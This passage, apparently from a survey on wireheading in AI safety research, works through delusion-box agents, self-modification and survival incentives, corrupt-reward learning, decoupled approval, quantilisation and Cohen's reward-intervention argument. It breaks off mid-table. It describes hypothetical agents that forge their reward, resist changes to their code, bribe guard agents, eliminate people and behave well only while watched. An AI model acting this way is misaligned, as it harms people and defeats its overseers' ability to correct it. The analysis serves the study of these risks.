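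The threshold falls further if the agent can try the box once and return to its task if nothing happens. With $m$ steps left, a single failed attempt costs one honest reward, while a success brings the maximum on every step. Trying is then worthwhile when

$$P > \frac{\bar r}{m - (m-1)\,\bar r}$$

With 100 steps left, this threshold is about 0.08 for $\bar r = 0.9$ and about 0.01 for $\bar r = 0.5$. The reasoning is the same as for the agent in the previous section that tried action R to find out which program was true. A long horizon gives AIXI a reason to investigate even an unlikely box, if it expects to lose little reward by failing. If it expects people to shut it down for trying, the original threshold is closer to correct.

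After the switch, the chess agent must still send a move at each step, but its moves no longer affect its reward. Ring and Orseau break ties in alphabetical order, so the agent would play whichever move came first.

Requiring the agent to justify its actions more rigorously would not help. Ring and Orseau mention the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. This machine would use the box too, because doing so would increase its utility.

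### An agent with a goal instead of a reward

The goal-seeking agent has no reward channel. Its designer writes the goal into its utility function as a test of the agent's percepts. The agent can pass the test only once, and each step of delay halves the value of passing, so it tries to pass as soon as possible.

Suppose that the chess agent's goal is to receive three camera images in a row that show a checkmated opponent. Winning honestly takes it 10 moves, while the box could produce the three images in three steps. An honest win is worth at most $2^{-10}$. Using the box is worth at least $P \times 2^{-3}$, so the agent is sure to use it when

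$$P > 2^{3-10} = 2^{-7} \approx 0.008$$

In general, if faking takes $k$ steps and earning takes $l$, the threshold is $2^{k-l}$. When $k = l$, the threshold is 1 and faking has no advantage.

The threshold in this example is low largely because the agent is extremely impatient. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step instead of 0.5, the same saving of seven steps gives a threshold of $0.99^7$, or about 0.93. The argument still runs in the same direction, but a patient goal-seeker that is sure of winning honestly has much less to gain from the box. If it isn't sure of winning, honest play is worth less and the threshold drops.

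Removing the reward signal is therefore not enough to remove the incentive. The goal-seeking agent's designer wanted it to win the board game, but the agent's test for success refers only to images. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) considers the box an exact analogy to the rat experiments only for reward-maximisers, because it raises their reward just as the lever raised the rats' reward. He regards the box as a natural extension of the idea for an agent without a reward signal.

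### An agent that wants to predict

The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next percept. Studying the world could help it do this, but it can also make its percepts easy to predict, for example by programming the box to show a black image forever.

Ring and Orseau's argument uses the limit on prediction errors from the previous section, under which the number of errors needed to learn something is roughly the number of times its prior weight must double to reach one. Suppose all programs containing a delusion box have a combined weight of 1/1,024 and the true program is 500 bits long. The agent then needs about 10 errors to become confident that it has a box, but may need about 500 to learn exactly how its world works. Once programs with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent can avoid most of the other errors by using the box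 to block its real observations.

The prediction-seeking agent has less to gain from the box than the reward-maximiser does. If the world is simple enough, the agent will eventually predict it without error, and the black image will then offer no advantage over the real one. In a complicated world, learning to do this could take longer than the agent's horizon. Ring and Orseau give no threshold in terms of $\bar r$ for this case.

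The reward-maximiser can forge its reward signal and still observe its environment accurately, whereas the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations. Ring and Orseau note the resemblance to human drug use, but point out that the reward-maximiser keeps its ability to reason and to receive information. The other two agents are closer to human drug users in that respect, because they cut themselves off from real observations.

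### An agent that wants to know

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to eliminate as many candidate programs as possible. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the programs still consistent with the history. Only the utility $m$ steps ahead counts, so it doesn't matter how slowly the evidence comes in before then.

The box doesn't help this agent, because the agent already knows what its own program will print. Suppose eight programs contain a box and have a weight of 1/32 each, while programs without a box have a total weight of 3/4. If the agent makes the box print a constant image, it may eliminate every program without a box, which leaves a weight of 1/4. But all eight remaining programs predict that image, so the agent can't eliminate any more of them this way. If it looks at the inner environment instead, three observations that each eliminate half of the remaining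 programs will leave only the true one. Its utility is then −1/32 instead of −1/4.

Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not use the delusion box consistently, though it may use it occasionally, for example to find out whether it has one. They suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, since it is the only one of the four agents whose goal concerns the world outside its own inputs.

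The obvious drawback of this suggestion is that the agent has no task, so it will play chess only if chess is informative. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objects that the agent's utility and time weighting are very specialised, whereas designers need a way to keep many kinds of agents from deluding themselves. He proposes defining utility over the agent's learned model of the world.

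Noise is also a problem for this agent. Each toss of a coin eliminates half of the remaining deterministic programs, so the agent could meet its aim by watching coin tosses forever. In 2013, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter published a version for probabilistic environments. This version values information about which environment is the true one, so an agent that knows the coin is fair learns nothing from another toss. This is a more sensible notion of knowledge, but the agent still has no task to perform.

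### Putting the code within reach

The agents discussed so far could change their inputs but not their own code. Ring and Orseau's companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, let agents modify their own code and let the environment read it. Such an agent can turn itself into a program that no longer pursues its original aim, which Ring and Orseau treat as a kind of death.

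The "simpleton gambit" is a test case in which the environment offers the agent a benefit in return for becoming a trivial program. If the offer is a reward of 1 for ever and the agent believes it, a reward-maximiser has no reason to refuse, because its utility function assigns no value to remaining intelligent.

In the delusion paper, the environment can write the code as well as read it. An action now has three parts:

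$$a_t = \langle d_t,\; a^e_t,\; c'_t \rangle$$

The new part, $c'_t$, is the code the agent proposes to run next. The environment returns the ordinary observation and the code that will actually run, $c_t$. This may differ from $c'_t$ because someone in the inner environment may have intervened. The agent is still not a fully physical machine, since only the text of its program is inside the environment, and an infinitely fast computer outside executes it.

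The value calculation has to change as well. AIXI assumes it will choose the best action at every later step, which is wrong if a different program may be choosing its actions by then. The modifiable agent instead predicts what its future code will do and judges the result by its current utility function.

This protects the agent from the obvious mistake of rewriting its utility function to return 1 for every history, because the rewrite would not improve the future as scored by the current function. Everitt et al. (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, concluded that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the consequences of modification and uses the current utility function to evaluate them. Ring and Orseau's equation meets both conditions. The delusion box remains attractive because it produces rewards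 that the current utility function counts in full.

### The survival agent

Ring and Orseau study mortality on its own by defining an agent whose only aim is to keep its original code. Its utility is 1 at each step where the code is unchanged and 0 otherwise, and it weights the next $m$ steps equally.

This agent has some reason to learn about its surroundings, because knowledge helps it avoid danger. But it will stop exploring in some environments. Ring and Orseau describe one in which action 1 is always safe, while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent is confident enough that its world works like this, it never takes action 0 again. If action 0 later became harmless or even useful, the agent would not find out.

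The proof uses the same technique Orseau used to show that AIXI can stop exploring too early. The problem is especially easy to see in a survival agent. If action 1 preserves the agent's code at every step, it already yields the maximum utility, so nothing the agent could discover about action 0 would improve on it.

The survival agent would probably leave the delusion box alone, because forged percepts don't reveal threats to its code. Ring and Orseau agree, except for environments that modify any agent that doesn't use the box.

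### Why maximising reward becomes surviving

The central result of the second part concerns a reward-maximiser with a delusion box and code that could be overwritten. Ring and Orseau argue that, under two special conditions, the optimal version of this agent behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent.

Under the first condition, the agent's code can only be the original or a "simpleton", a fixed program that makes the same move at every step, sets the box to output 0 and proposes itself as the next code. The simpleton therefore always receives a reward of 0.

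The other condition is that the percept has room for everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, alongside the reward the agent forges. The agent can therefore use the box without losing information about that environment.

The equivalence then takes only a few steps:

1. If the original code is running, it behaves optimally and sets the box to output a reward of 1.
2. If the simpleton is running, the reward is 0.
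3. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is running.
4. The total reward over the next $m$ steps equals the number of those steps on which the original code runs, which is also what the survival agent maximises.

This total does not include the honest reward. Suppose that the chess agent plans 100 steps ahead, and that each step carries a 1% chance that someone will replace its code with the simpleton. Its expected total reward is about 63. Playing better chess would not change this figure, but reducing the risk to 0.1% per step would raise it to about 95.

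The agent can work to reduce the risk without losing reward. The program part of its action keeps the forged reward at 1, so the agent can use the other part, which acts on the inner environment, to defend itself. In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent values survival because of the forged reward, and forging it doesn't make the agent less able to protect itself. This weakens the case for Hutter's expectation that concern for survival would keep AIXI from hacking its reward. His reasoning would be stronger if hacking damaged the agent's judgement or hid dangers from it, as drugs can do to people.

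The equivalence depends on the first condition. Suppose the original code could also be replaced by a slightly cleverer simpleton, which sets the box to output 1 and does nothing else. The survival agent would count this as death, but the reward-maximiser would lose no reward as long as nothing threatened the new program. A reward-maximiser therefore has reason to preserve its own code only when an intelligent defender is needed to keep the rewards coming.

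What the agent does also depends on the range of its rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses a different definition of death, which doesn't require editable code. It treats the probability missing from Solomonoff's weights as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die. A dead agent receives no further percepts, so death adds 0 to its total reward. That is the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, but the best possible outcome if they run from −1 to 0. Ring and Orseau's result depends on the range in the same way. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 and the simpleton still received 0, replacement would give the agent the highest possible reward.

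### The other agents under threat

The goal-seeker has a harder problem than the reward-maximiser, because it has to replace the images that could warn it of danger. Ring and Orseau consider two outcomes likely. The agent may first look for a safe state in the inner environment, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box for long enough to reach its goal. Or it may pursue the goal honestly, although it may prefer the box if honest pursuit is itself dangerous.

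The prediction-seeker can again run only two programs, its original code or the simpleton. This time the simpleton sets the box to pass on the inner environment's output unchanged, which causes many prediction errors in a complicated world. The agent therefore does best by keeping its original code, and it behaves much like a survival agent. But it cannot see the world while it uses the box. It has to look at the world to live longer, and each look may cause a prediction error.

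Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeker does not reduce to a survival agent. They explain this with a related agent that scores 1 whenever a percept differs from its prediction. If modification leaves it receiving only predictable zeros, it has to stay intact to be surprised. It must also keep finding things that surprise it, so it goes on studying the inner environment, though more timidly than an immortal agent would.

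Even the knowledge-seeker, which has little use for the delusion box, has an incentive to prevent changes to its code. Its interest in the real world therefore doesn't mean it will accept correction from its operators.

### How much the arguments establish

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for something more rigorous. Hibbard also notes that the arguments for the first three agents look formal but are not complete proofs. Some details are loose; for example, the definition of the survival agent's utility at a given step uses the code after that step, but the argument for the equivalence uses the code before it. The two differ by only one step at the edge of the horizon, so the mismatch doesn't affect the conclusion.

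The threshold for the reward-maximiser is calculated correctly and doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior. Hibbard points out that the arguments allow any probability distribution over histories, however the agent computes it. He finds that they also apply to an agent that relies on its single most probable model instead of a mixture. A simpler learner therefore has the same incentive once it knows about the box.

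Whether the agent will learn about the box is less certain. Ring and Orseau assume enough exploration, but AIXI sometimes explores too little. An agent with a dogmatic prior might believe that touching the box brings permanent punishment, and so never test this. Even an agent that believes the box exists still has to find a program that works. The threshold is the strength of belief at which an agent would act, but a universal agent may not reach it.

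Forcing the agent to explore would settle the question, but it could kill the agent. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, the paper that introduced Self-AIXI, notes that agents meeting the stronger standards of asymptotic optimality die with certainty. To meet those standards, an agent must explore so thoroughly that it also tries actions that might be fatal.

The arguments about the knowledge-seeker's immunity and about survival concern agents that already know the true environment, so they may not hold for agents that have to learn it. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to converge to the same behaviour, "as for AIXI", but Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not always converge. The survival agent's failure to explore is another case of the same problem. Orseau later partly supported the expectation for knowledge-seekers by proving that such an agent is asymptotically optimal for certain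 time weightings in deterministic environments. Because it values information, it has a reason to keep exploring that AIXI may lack.

The result about survival applies only to agents that take account of their own code. AIXI's original equation doesn't include the agent's code, so AIXI might use the delusion box while ignoring threats to the computer that runs it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, warn that an agent may behave very riskily if it doesn't recognise that something outside it could alter its hardware or memory. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, describe a range of designs from AIXI, which is entirely outside its environment, to agents that are partly inside it, with opportunities for wireheading that differ between designs.

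The reward-maximiser in the survival argument uses the box because its utility function counts only the forged reward. It may still know exactly how badly it is doing at chess, since the second condition allows its percepts to contain the true reward alongside the forged one.

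## Can a learner tell true reward from corrupted reward?

A designer might build an agent that treats the reward signal it receives as evidence about the true reward, and that maximises the true reward rather than the signal. A forged signal would be useless to such an agent, provided the agent could recognise it as forged.

In 2017, Everitt and colleagues built a model to find out when a learner can do this. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard simple environment of reinforcement learning. It has a finite number of states, the agent always sees which state it is in, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. In their version, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C$ turns it into the observed reward:

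$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

In the house robot's shower, for example, $C_s$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The corruption function stays the same over time and never alters the agent's information about its state. Both simplifications make the problem easier than that of a delusion box, which can forge the whole percept.

A policy's regret is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for that environment. Since the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, the policy's score is its highest regret across a class of environments. Regret per step lies between 0 and 1.

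### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the robot can be in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or in the kitchen, where it observes 0. Two hypotheses fit these observations equally well.

| Hypothesis | True reward in shower | True reward in kitchen | Observed (shower, kitchen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shower is good and nothing is corrupt | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| The kitchen is good and both rewards are inverted | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |

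Each possible history is as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. A Bayesian robot therefore never changes their relative weights, however long it goes back and forth between the rooms.

If the robot spends a fraction $p$ of its time in the shower, it earns $p$ per step in the first world and $1-p$ in the second. It could have earned 1 in either world, so its regret is $1-p$ in the first and $p$ in the second, and the larger of these is at least 1/2. The worst policies have a worst-case regret of 1, so no policy can do better than half of that, and tossing a coin to choose a room achieves half.

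The general proof gives every environment a mirror image like the second row of the table. It replaces each true reward with its opposite and adjusts the corruption function to cancel the change:

$$\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$$

Any policy produces the same histories in an environment and in its mirror image, and its true rewards in the two add up to $t$ over $t$ steps. Some environment has the largest gap between the best and worst policies' true rewards. Any policy's regrets in that environment and its mirror image add up to this gap, so at least one of them is at least half of it. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation.

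The theorem applies even to a learner with unlimited data and computing power. But it requires the class of environments to contain every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, so a learner can do better only if its designers can justify ruling some out.

### Assuming that corruption is rare

Everitt and colleagues limit how many states can be corrupt. They assume that the designers know some states are safe, perhaps those in which the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most $q$ of the other, "risky" states are corrupt. They don't assume that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because that fails in all of their examples, including the boat that scored highly while losing every race.

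They also make the environment easy. The agent can reach any state and stay there, and at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more. Their Theorem 16 shows that a Bayesian agent can still do almost as badly as possible, whether it maximises expected observed reward or expected true reward. With $n$ risky states, of which at least two may be corrupt, either kind of agent can have a long-run regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step.

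For example, suppose ten rooms show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two of these numbers are false. The first agent settles in the room that shows 1.0. The second agent visits every room and then settles in the one with the highest expected true reward according to its prior, which may well be the same room. But that room's true reward could be 0.1, and the room that shows 0.1 could have a true reward of 1. The assumptions allow this because only two rooms are corrupt, and the agent could not detect it from any observation. It would then earn 0.1 per step for ever instead of 1. The same construction would work for any other room its prior favoured.

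The second agent does not seek false reward, but it can reach the same outcome as an agent that does. Using reward as evidence instead of as a target is therefore not enough by itself to prevent that outcome.

This is a worst case, and a Bayesian agent may do well on average if its prior is accurate. The theorem also excludes some very even priors, under which no single room is preferred. I would still take the worst case seriously, because corruption that inflates a state's reward also makes the agent choose that state. The boat went to the lagoon and the robot went to the shower because the observed reward there was inflated.

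### Reports about other states

An ordinary reinforcement learner sees the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the reward it sees there is inflated, it never receives evidence of the error. Decoupled data can provide that evidence because they describe the reward of states other than the current one. For example, a robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it is good to stand in the shower.

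In the formal version, the agent in each state receives a report about another state chosen at random, though some reports may be blank. Suppose there are three rooms, at most one of which corrupts the reports the robot receives there, and the robot has collected the following reports.

| Where the robot is | Reported reward of shower | Reported reward of kitchen | Reported reward of hall |
|---|---|---|---|
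| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Hall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Majority | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

An ordinary learner would see only the diagonal of this table, which is 1 for the shower, 0.9 for the kitchen and 0.5 for the hall. It couldn't tell which one, if any, was false, and would probably choose the shower. With all nine reports, the robot can work out that the shower is corrupt, because otherwise the kitchen and the hall would both have to be corrupt, and at most one room is.

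By Theorem 19, the agent can learn the true reward of a state if it receives reports about that state from at least one state that the designers know to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states. With more than $2q$ reports, the correct ones are always in the majority because at most $q$ can be wrong. If every state meets one of these conditions, the agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time, and the regret per step of the Bayesian agent that maximises true reward falls to zero.

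The guaranteed time can be very long. The proof uses an agent that wanders at random, and its bound is

$$4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions, and $D$ the longest expected journey between two states for an agent that knows the way. For the three rooms, with three actions and $D = 1$, this gives 972 steps. With 100 states, three actions and $D = 10$, it gives about $10^{17}$. An agent that explored more sensibly would need far fewer steps, so the theorem is useful mainly for its conditions on the data.

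Everitt and colleagues use these conditions to compare several sources of data. Ordinary reward meets them only if there is no corruption. Stories about human life do better, since an agent can hear a story about almost any situation from almost anywhere. Careful human evaluations also do well if the agent receives them in a safe place.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers the reward from a person's actions, is a borderline case. The actions mostly provide information about states the person can reach from the current one. In the paper's example, a robot always misreads what the person does in one of two states. The robot can explain the data either by a faulty sensor in that state or by the person liking that state. If it considers faults unlikely, it stays there permanently and has the maximum regret. This example is harder to construct than the one for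 ordinary reward, so such agents may be less vulnerable.

The faults discussed so far depend on where the agent is. A mistake in the evaluator's own judgement would appear in every report, so a majority vote would not reveal it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes one such mistake. People's reward functions often mix what they want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it, so a false belief about the means distorts the reward wherever the agent is.

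### Asking about one action while taking another

A later method applies the same idea to actions instead of places. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers a judge who rates each action by its overall consequences. Since the rating already takes the future into account, the agent looks for the action with the highest rating. At each step it draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks for a rating of the other. It then learns only from that rating.

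Suppose the judge gives 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and that tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives at that step. An ordinary learner receives 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled learner that tampers with probability $p$ receives average ratings of

$$1 + 10p \;\text{ for working}, \qquad 0 + 10p \;\text{ for tampering}$$

Tampering raises both ratings equally, so working is still rated 1 higher. Uesato and colleagues prove that this kind of corruption doesn't change the expected policy update. The judge doesn't have to notice the tampering or even know it is possible.

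The proof depends on the corruption adding the same amount to every rating. If a personal assistant persuades its user to approve of persuasion in particular, the 10 might go only to the tampering action. Tampering would then average $10p$ and working 1, so an agent that already tampered more than one time in ten would learn to do it more. The method also needs a judge who understands each action's consequences well enough to rate it.

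Uesato and colleagues tested the method in the simulated 3D world that *REALab* (2020) describes. Feedback there passes through physical registers that the agent can disturb, for example by pushing a block. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled agents avoided it and still performed their tasks well. *REALab* acknowledges that the platform offers fewer ways to tamper than the real world, and that its registers play a smaller part in the tasks than people do in real ones. The results therefore support the theory under conditions close to its assumptions, but the experiments didn't test how a decoupled agent would treat a person it could persuade.

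A later method called MONA, which David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed with Filan (2025), also relies on approval. It optimises one action at a time against a person's view of whether the action is generally good, and aims to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps.

### Choosing at random among the good options

Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can limit the damage from corrupted reward without finding out which states are corrupt, even when only ordinary reward is available. They use quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold $\delta$, and stays there.

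Suppose there are 1,000 states, one of which is corrupt, and high rewards are as common as the earlier assumptions require. With a threshold of about 0.97, at least 32 states qualify. The agent has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one, and otherwise earns at least 0.97 per step. In general, the best threshold is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, and it guarantees that regret per step is at most

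$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

Here this is about 0.06. The two Bayesian agents can have a regret close to 1 under the same assumptions. Randomising helps because an environment can place its false reward on the state a maximiser is sure to choose, but can't do this to an agent whose choice is unpredictable.

Everitt and colleagues also ran an experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0. Either one, two or four good tiles were worth 0.9 each, and the rest were worth 0.1. The researchers compared quantilisation with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the best, and with a "softmax" version of Q-learning that chooses more randomly. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

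| Agent | 1 good tile | 2 good tiles | 4 good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning's observed reward was about 0.92 in every case, so anyone watching only that number would have thought it was doing very well. Softmax's randomness helped little because the agent still spent most of its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents did much better on average, but the standard deviation of their true reward was as high as 0.45 because each run's result depended on which tile the agent happened to settle on.

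For this grid, the theorem's formula gives a threshold of 0.8 and a guaranteed true reward of at least 0.64. With one good tile, the agent earned only 0.05. The guarantee depends heavily on the theorem's assumption that high rewards are common, which fails here because most tiles were worth 0.1.

Whether quantilisation would prevent wireheading also depends on how common wireheading policies are among the high-scoring ones. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent willing to give up that difference could choose among many ways of winning. Everitt and colleagues suggest that wireheading policies may be rare, because overriding a sensor can take a long and precise series of actions. But they could also be numerous. Once a chess agent has rewired its sensor, any moves bring the maximum reward, so one successful method of rewiring yields a huge number of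 high-scoring policies.

For this reason, the general version of their agent chooses between policies that get their reward from different states. It must first estimate the value of every policy, and Everitt and colleagues describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

### Testing where the reward comes from

The agents in the 2017 model can't examine how a reward reaches them, but a capable agent in the real world could. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that such an agent would do so and then take control of its reward.

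Their example begins with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. The box is always right, so the designers have already solved the problem of judging the world correctly. The agent has at least two hypotheses about its reward:

- The reward is the number on the box. Cohen calls this the distal model, because the box is further from the agent.
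- The reward is the number that the camera sees. This is the proximal model.

If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit the whole history. In a short account that The Decoder reprinted, Cohen and Hutter describe a simple way for the agent to test which is right. It puts a piece of paper showing a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model, and from then on the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

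As with a single try of the delusion box, the test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the proximal model is unlikely.

The experiment shows only that the number received doesn't always equal the number on the box. An agent that maximises the number received doesn't need to know anything more. But an agent that treats the number as evidence about what its designers want could interpret the result in two ways. The designers may care about the box, in which case the paper has corrupted the report, or they may have wanted a high number in front of the camera all along. Both interpretations predict the same observations, as do the two hypotheses about the shower and the kitchen.

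Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent can never distinguish a message from what it is about. Reports from other states don't remove the difficulty, because they are messages too. Theorem 19 avoids it by assuming that enough of the reports are true. Without such an assumption, which of the two interpretations the agent favors depends on its prior.

### What the argument assumes

In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen goes through six assumptions. Four lead to the experiment and its result, and the other two lead from there to a conflict with people.

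The agent must form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that faces a series of unfamiliar video games and can do well only by working out what scores points. Critics object that training may produce policies that earn reward without aiming at it. Cohen replies that an agent that has to discover its goal as it goes along must treat some observations as evidence about that goal, and could interfere with those observations.

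The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes giving up some reward for information when the information is worth it. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless someone makes a special effort to prevent this.

I find the third assumption, that the agent doesn't start out heavily biased towards the distal model, the easiest to doubt for narrow tasks. Cohen agrees that it fails for a chess program. "I am rewarded for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a way of interfering with it. Solomonoff's prior could give the longer hypothesis so little weight that the agent would never think it worth testing. But an agent that works in the physical world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal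 model needs few extra bits.

Designers could try to create the bias through training, by occasionally covering the camera themselves and pressing a button to signal that the reward doesn't count. But the agent could then hypothesize that the reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. This is slightly more complicated than the original hypothesis, but it still fits all the data. Cohen thinks that enough such measures might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and would like others to investigate.

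Fourth, the agent must be able to run experiments without giving up much reward. An agent that counts only its next five rewards cannot do this, since a single test uses up a large share of what it values. An agent with very few actions may be unable to experiment at all. For example, it is hard to see how a chess program could test its reward channel by moving pieces.

These four assumptions give the agent an incentive to tamper. The danger comes from its efforts to keep its reward secure, since tampering alone need not endanger anyone. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* illustrates this with an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person over its camera and eliminates anyone who might remove the photograph. The agent can always use more energy to make its reward slightly more secure, for example by protecting the camera from comets, and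 it has no reason to leave any for growing food.

To get that far, the agent must have actions that would give it lasting control over its reward, and it must be able to beat the people who try to stop it. Cohen argues that a rich enough set of actions probably makes such control possible, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would find a way to gain it, even though taking over the world is very hard and powerful groups of people have tried and failed.

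The agent might not win if people had other capable agents to guard against it. Cohen replies that a stronger agent could offer these guards maximum reward for ever in return for not interfering, and that they would have no reason to refuse. His reply assumes that the guards are also long-term reward-maximisers. Guards that plan only a few steps ahead, or that don't maximise reward at all, might have no reason to accept.

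Cohen and colleagues discuss several designs that might break one of the assumptions, including short planning horizons, imitation of people and quantilisation, but have concerns about each. Cohen also accepts that an agent too weak to take over would do badly by tampering openly, since its operators would switch it off. Such an agent might behave well for a long time, but only while it expected its operators to notice tampering.

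## Does it help to value states of the world instead of the reward signal?

The agents in the previous section had to work out what was valuable from a signal that might be false. A designer who already knows what the agent should value can replace the signal with a utility function. But Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has one and still uses the delusion box, because its function tests camera images. A function of the chessboard would avoid that problem, but no agent has direct access to the board, so the function has to be computed from something else.

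### Computing utility from a model of the world

In 2012 Hibbard proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then applies its utility function to the world as the model represents it. Hibbard took the idea from the way he thinks about his dogs. While they are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness and judges it by what he believes about them, whatever he is looking at. Watching a film doesn't affect this judgement, because he knows the film is make-believe.

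Formally, the model is the program $q$ that best explains the history, taking its prior weight into account. The program may involve chance, and it has internal states that the agent doesn't observe. The utility of a history $h$ is an average over every sequence of internal states $z$ that the program could have gone through, weighted by probability:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

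Suppose the chess agent's utility is 1 if it has checkmated its opponent and 0 otherwise. The game is over, but the agent hasn't seen the result, and its model gives a win a probability of 0.38. Its expected utility is therefore 0.38. If it tapes a photograph of a checkmate over its camera, the model attributes the image to the photograph, so the expected utility stays at 0.38. This works only if the history includes the agent's actions, because the images alone don't show whether the camera is facing the photograph or the board.

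The reasoning extends to any utility function $u(s)$ of the state of the world. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter convert such a function into a function of histories by taking its expected value:

$$\tilde u(h) = \mathbb{E}[\,u(s) \mid h\,]$$

This value, averaged over all the histories a policy might produce, equals the expected utility of the states the policy brings about. A policy can therefore raise the average only by improving those states, provided the agent uses the same model to predict its observations and to interpret them.

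Observing the board accurately doesn't raise expected utility directly either, but it can help the agent choose its later actions. One of Hibbard's two worked examples quantifies this. A hidden switch is either on or off, and every fourth step it moves to a random position. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. It normally observes the switch, but it can overwrite the observation with any value. If it does so for a step or two and then stops, the observation returns to its earlier value, so the agent learns that there is a switch behind the observation.

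An agent that keeps watching is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so its average utility is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. An agent that always overwrites its observations can only guess, so it averages 0.5. In the other example, utility depends on a variable the agent never observes directly, and the agent again leaves its observations alone.

An agent's incentive to observe is only as strong as its need for information. The agent in the switch example needs to observe only once every four steps, and would lose nothing by overwriting its observations in between. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations, so it would have no reason either to delude itself or to avoid doing so.

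The designer must also write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests writing the function with descriptions that the agent matches to parts of its model once it has one. For example, if the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent has to find the parts of its model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. Until then, a separate training utility function would make it explore. If nothing matches the description, the agent fails or keeps searching. Chess is an easy case because the designer can program the whole model in advance. Hibbard expects the method to work for agents built for the physical world, but he has no general proof that they would not delude themselves.

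### Scoring imagined futures with the present reward function

Many agents already have a reward function, which is a program that reads observations and outputs a reward. A designer can keep this program and change only how the agent plans with it. Everitt and Hutter contrast two sums:

$$U_{\text{signal}} = \sum_{k} \gamma^k\, r_k \qquad\qquad U_{\text{present}} = \sum_{k} \gamma^k\, R_t(h_k)$$

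Here $r_k$ is the reward the agent will receive at step $k$, $R_t$ is its reward function at the current step $t$, and $h_k$ is the simulated history up to step $k$. The agent computes the sum on the left by predicting its future rewards, and the sum on the right by predicting what will happen and applying $R_t$ to the predicted histories.

Suppose the chess agent wins half its games, its reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and its reward function detects checkmate in the camera image. Its options then rank differently under the two sums. The table shows the average reward per game.

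| Plan | Future signals | Present function |
|---|---|---|
| Play honestly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
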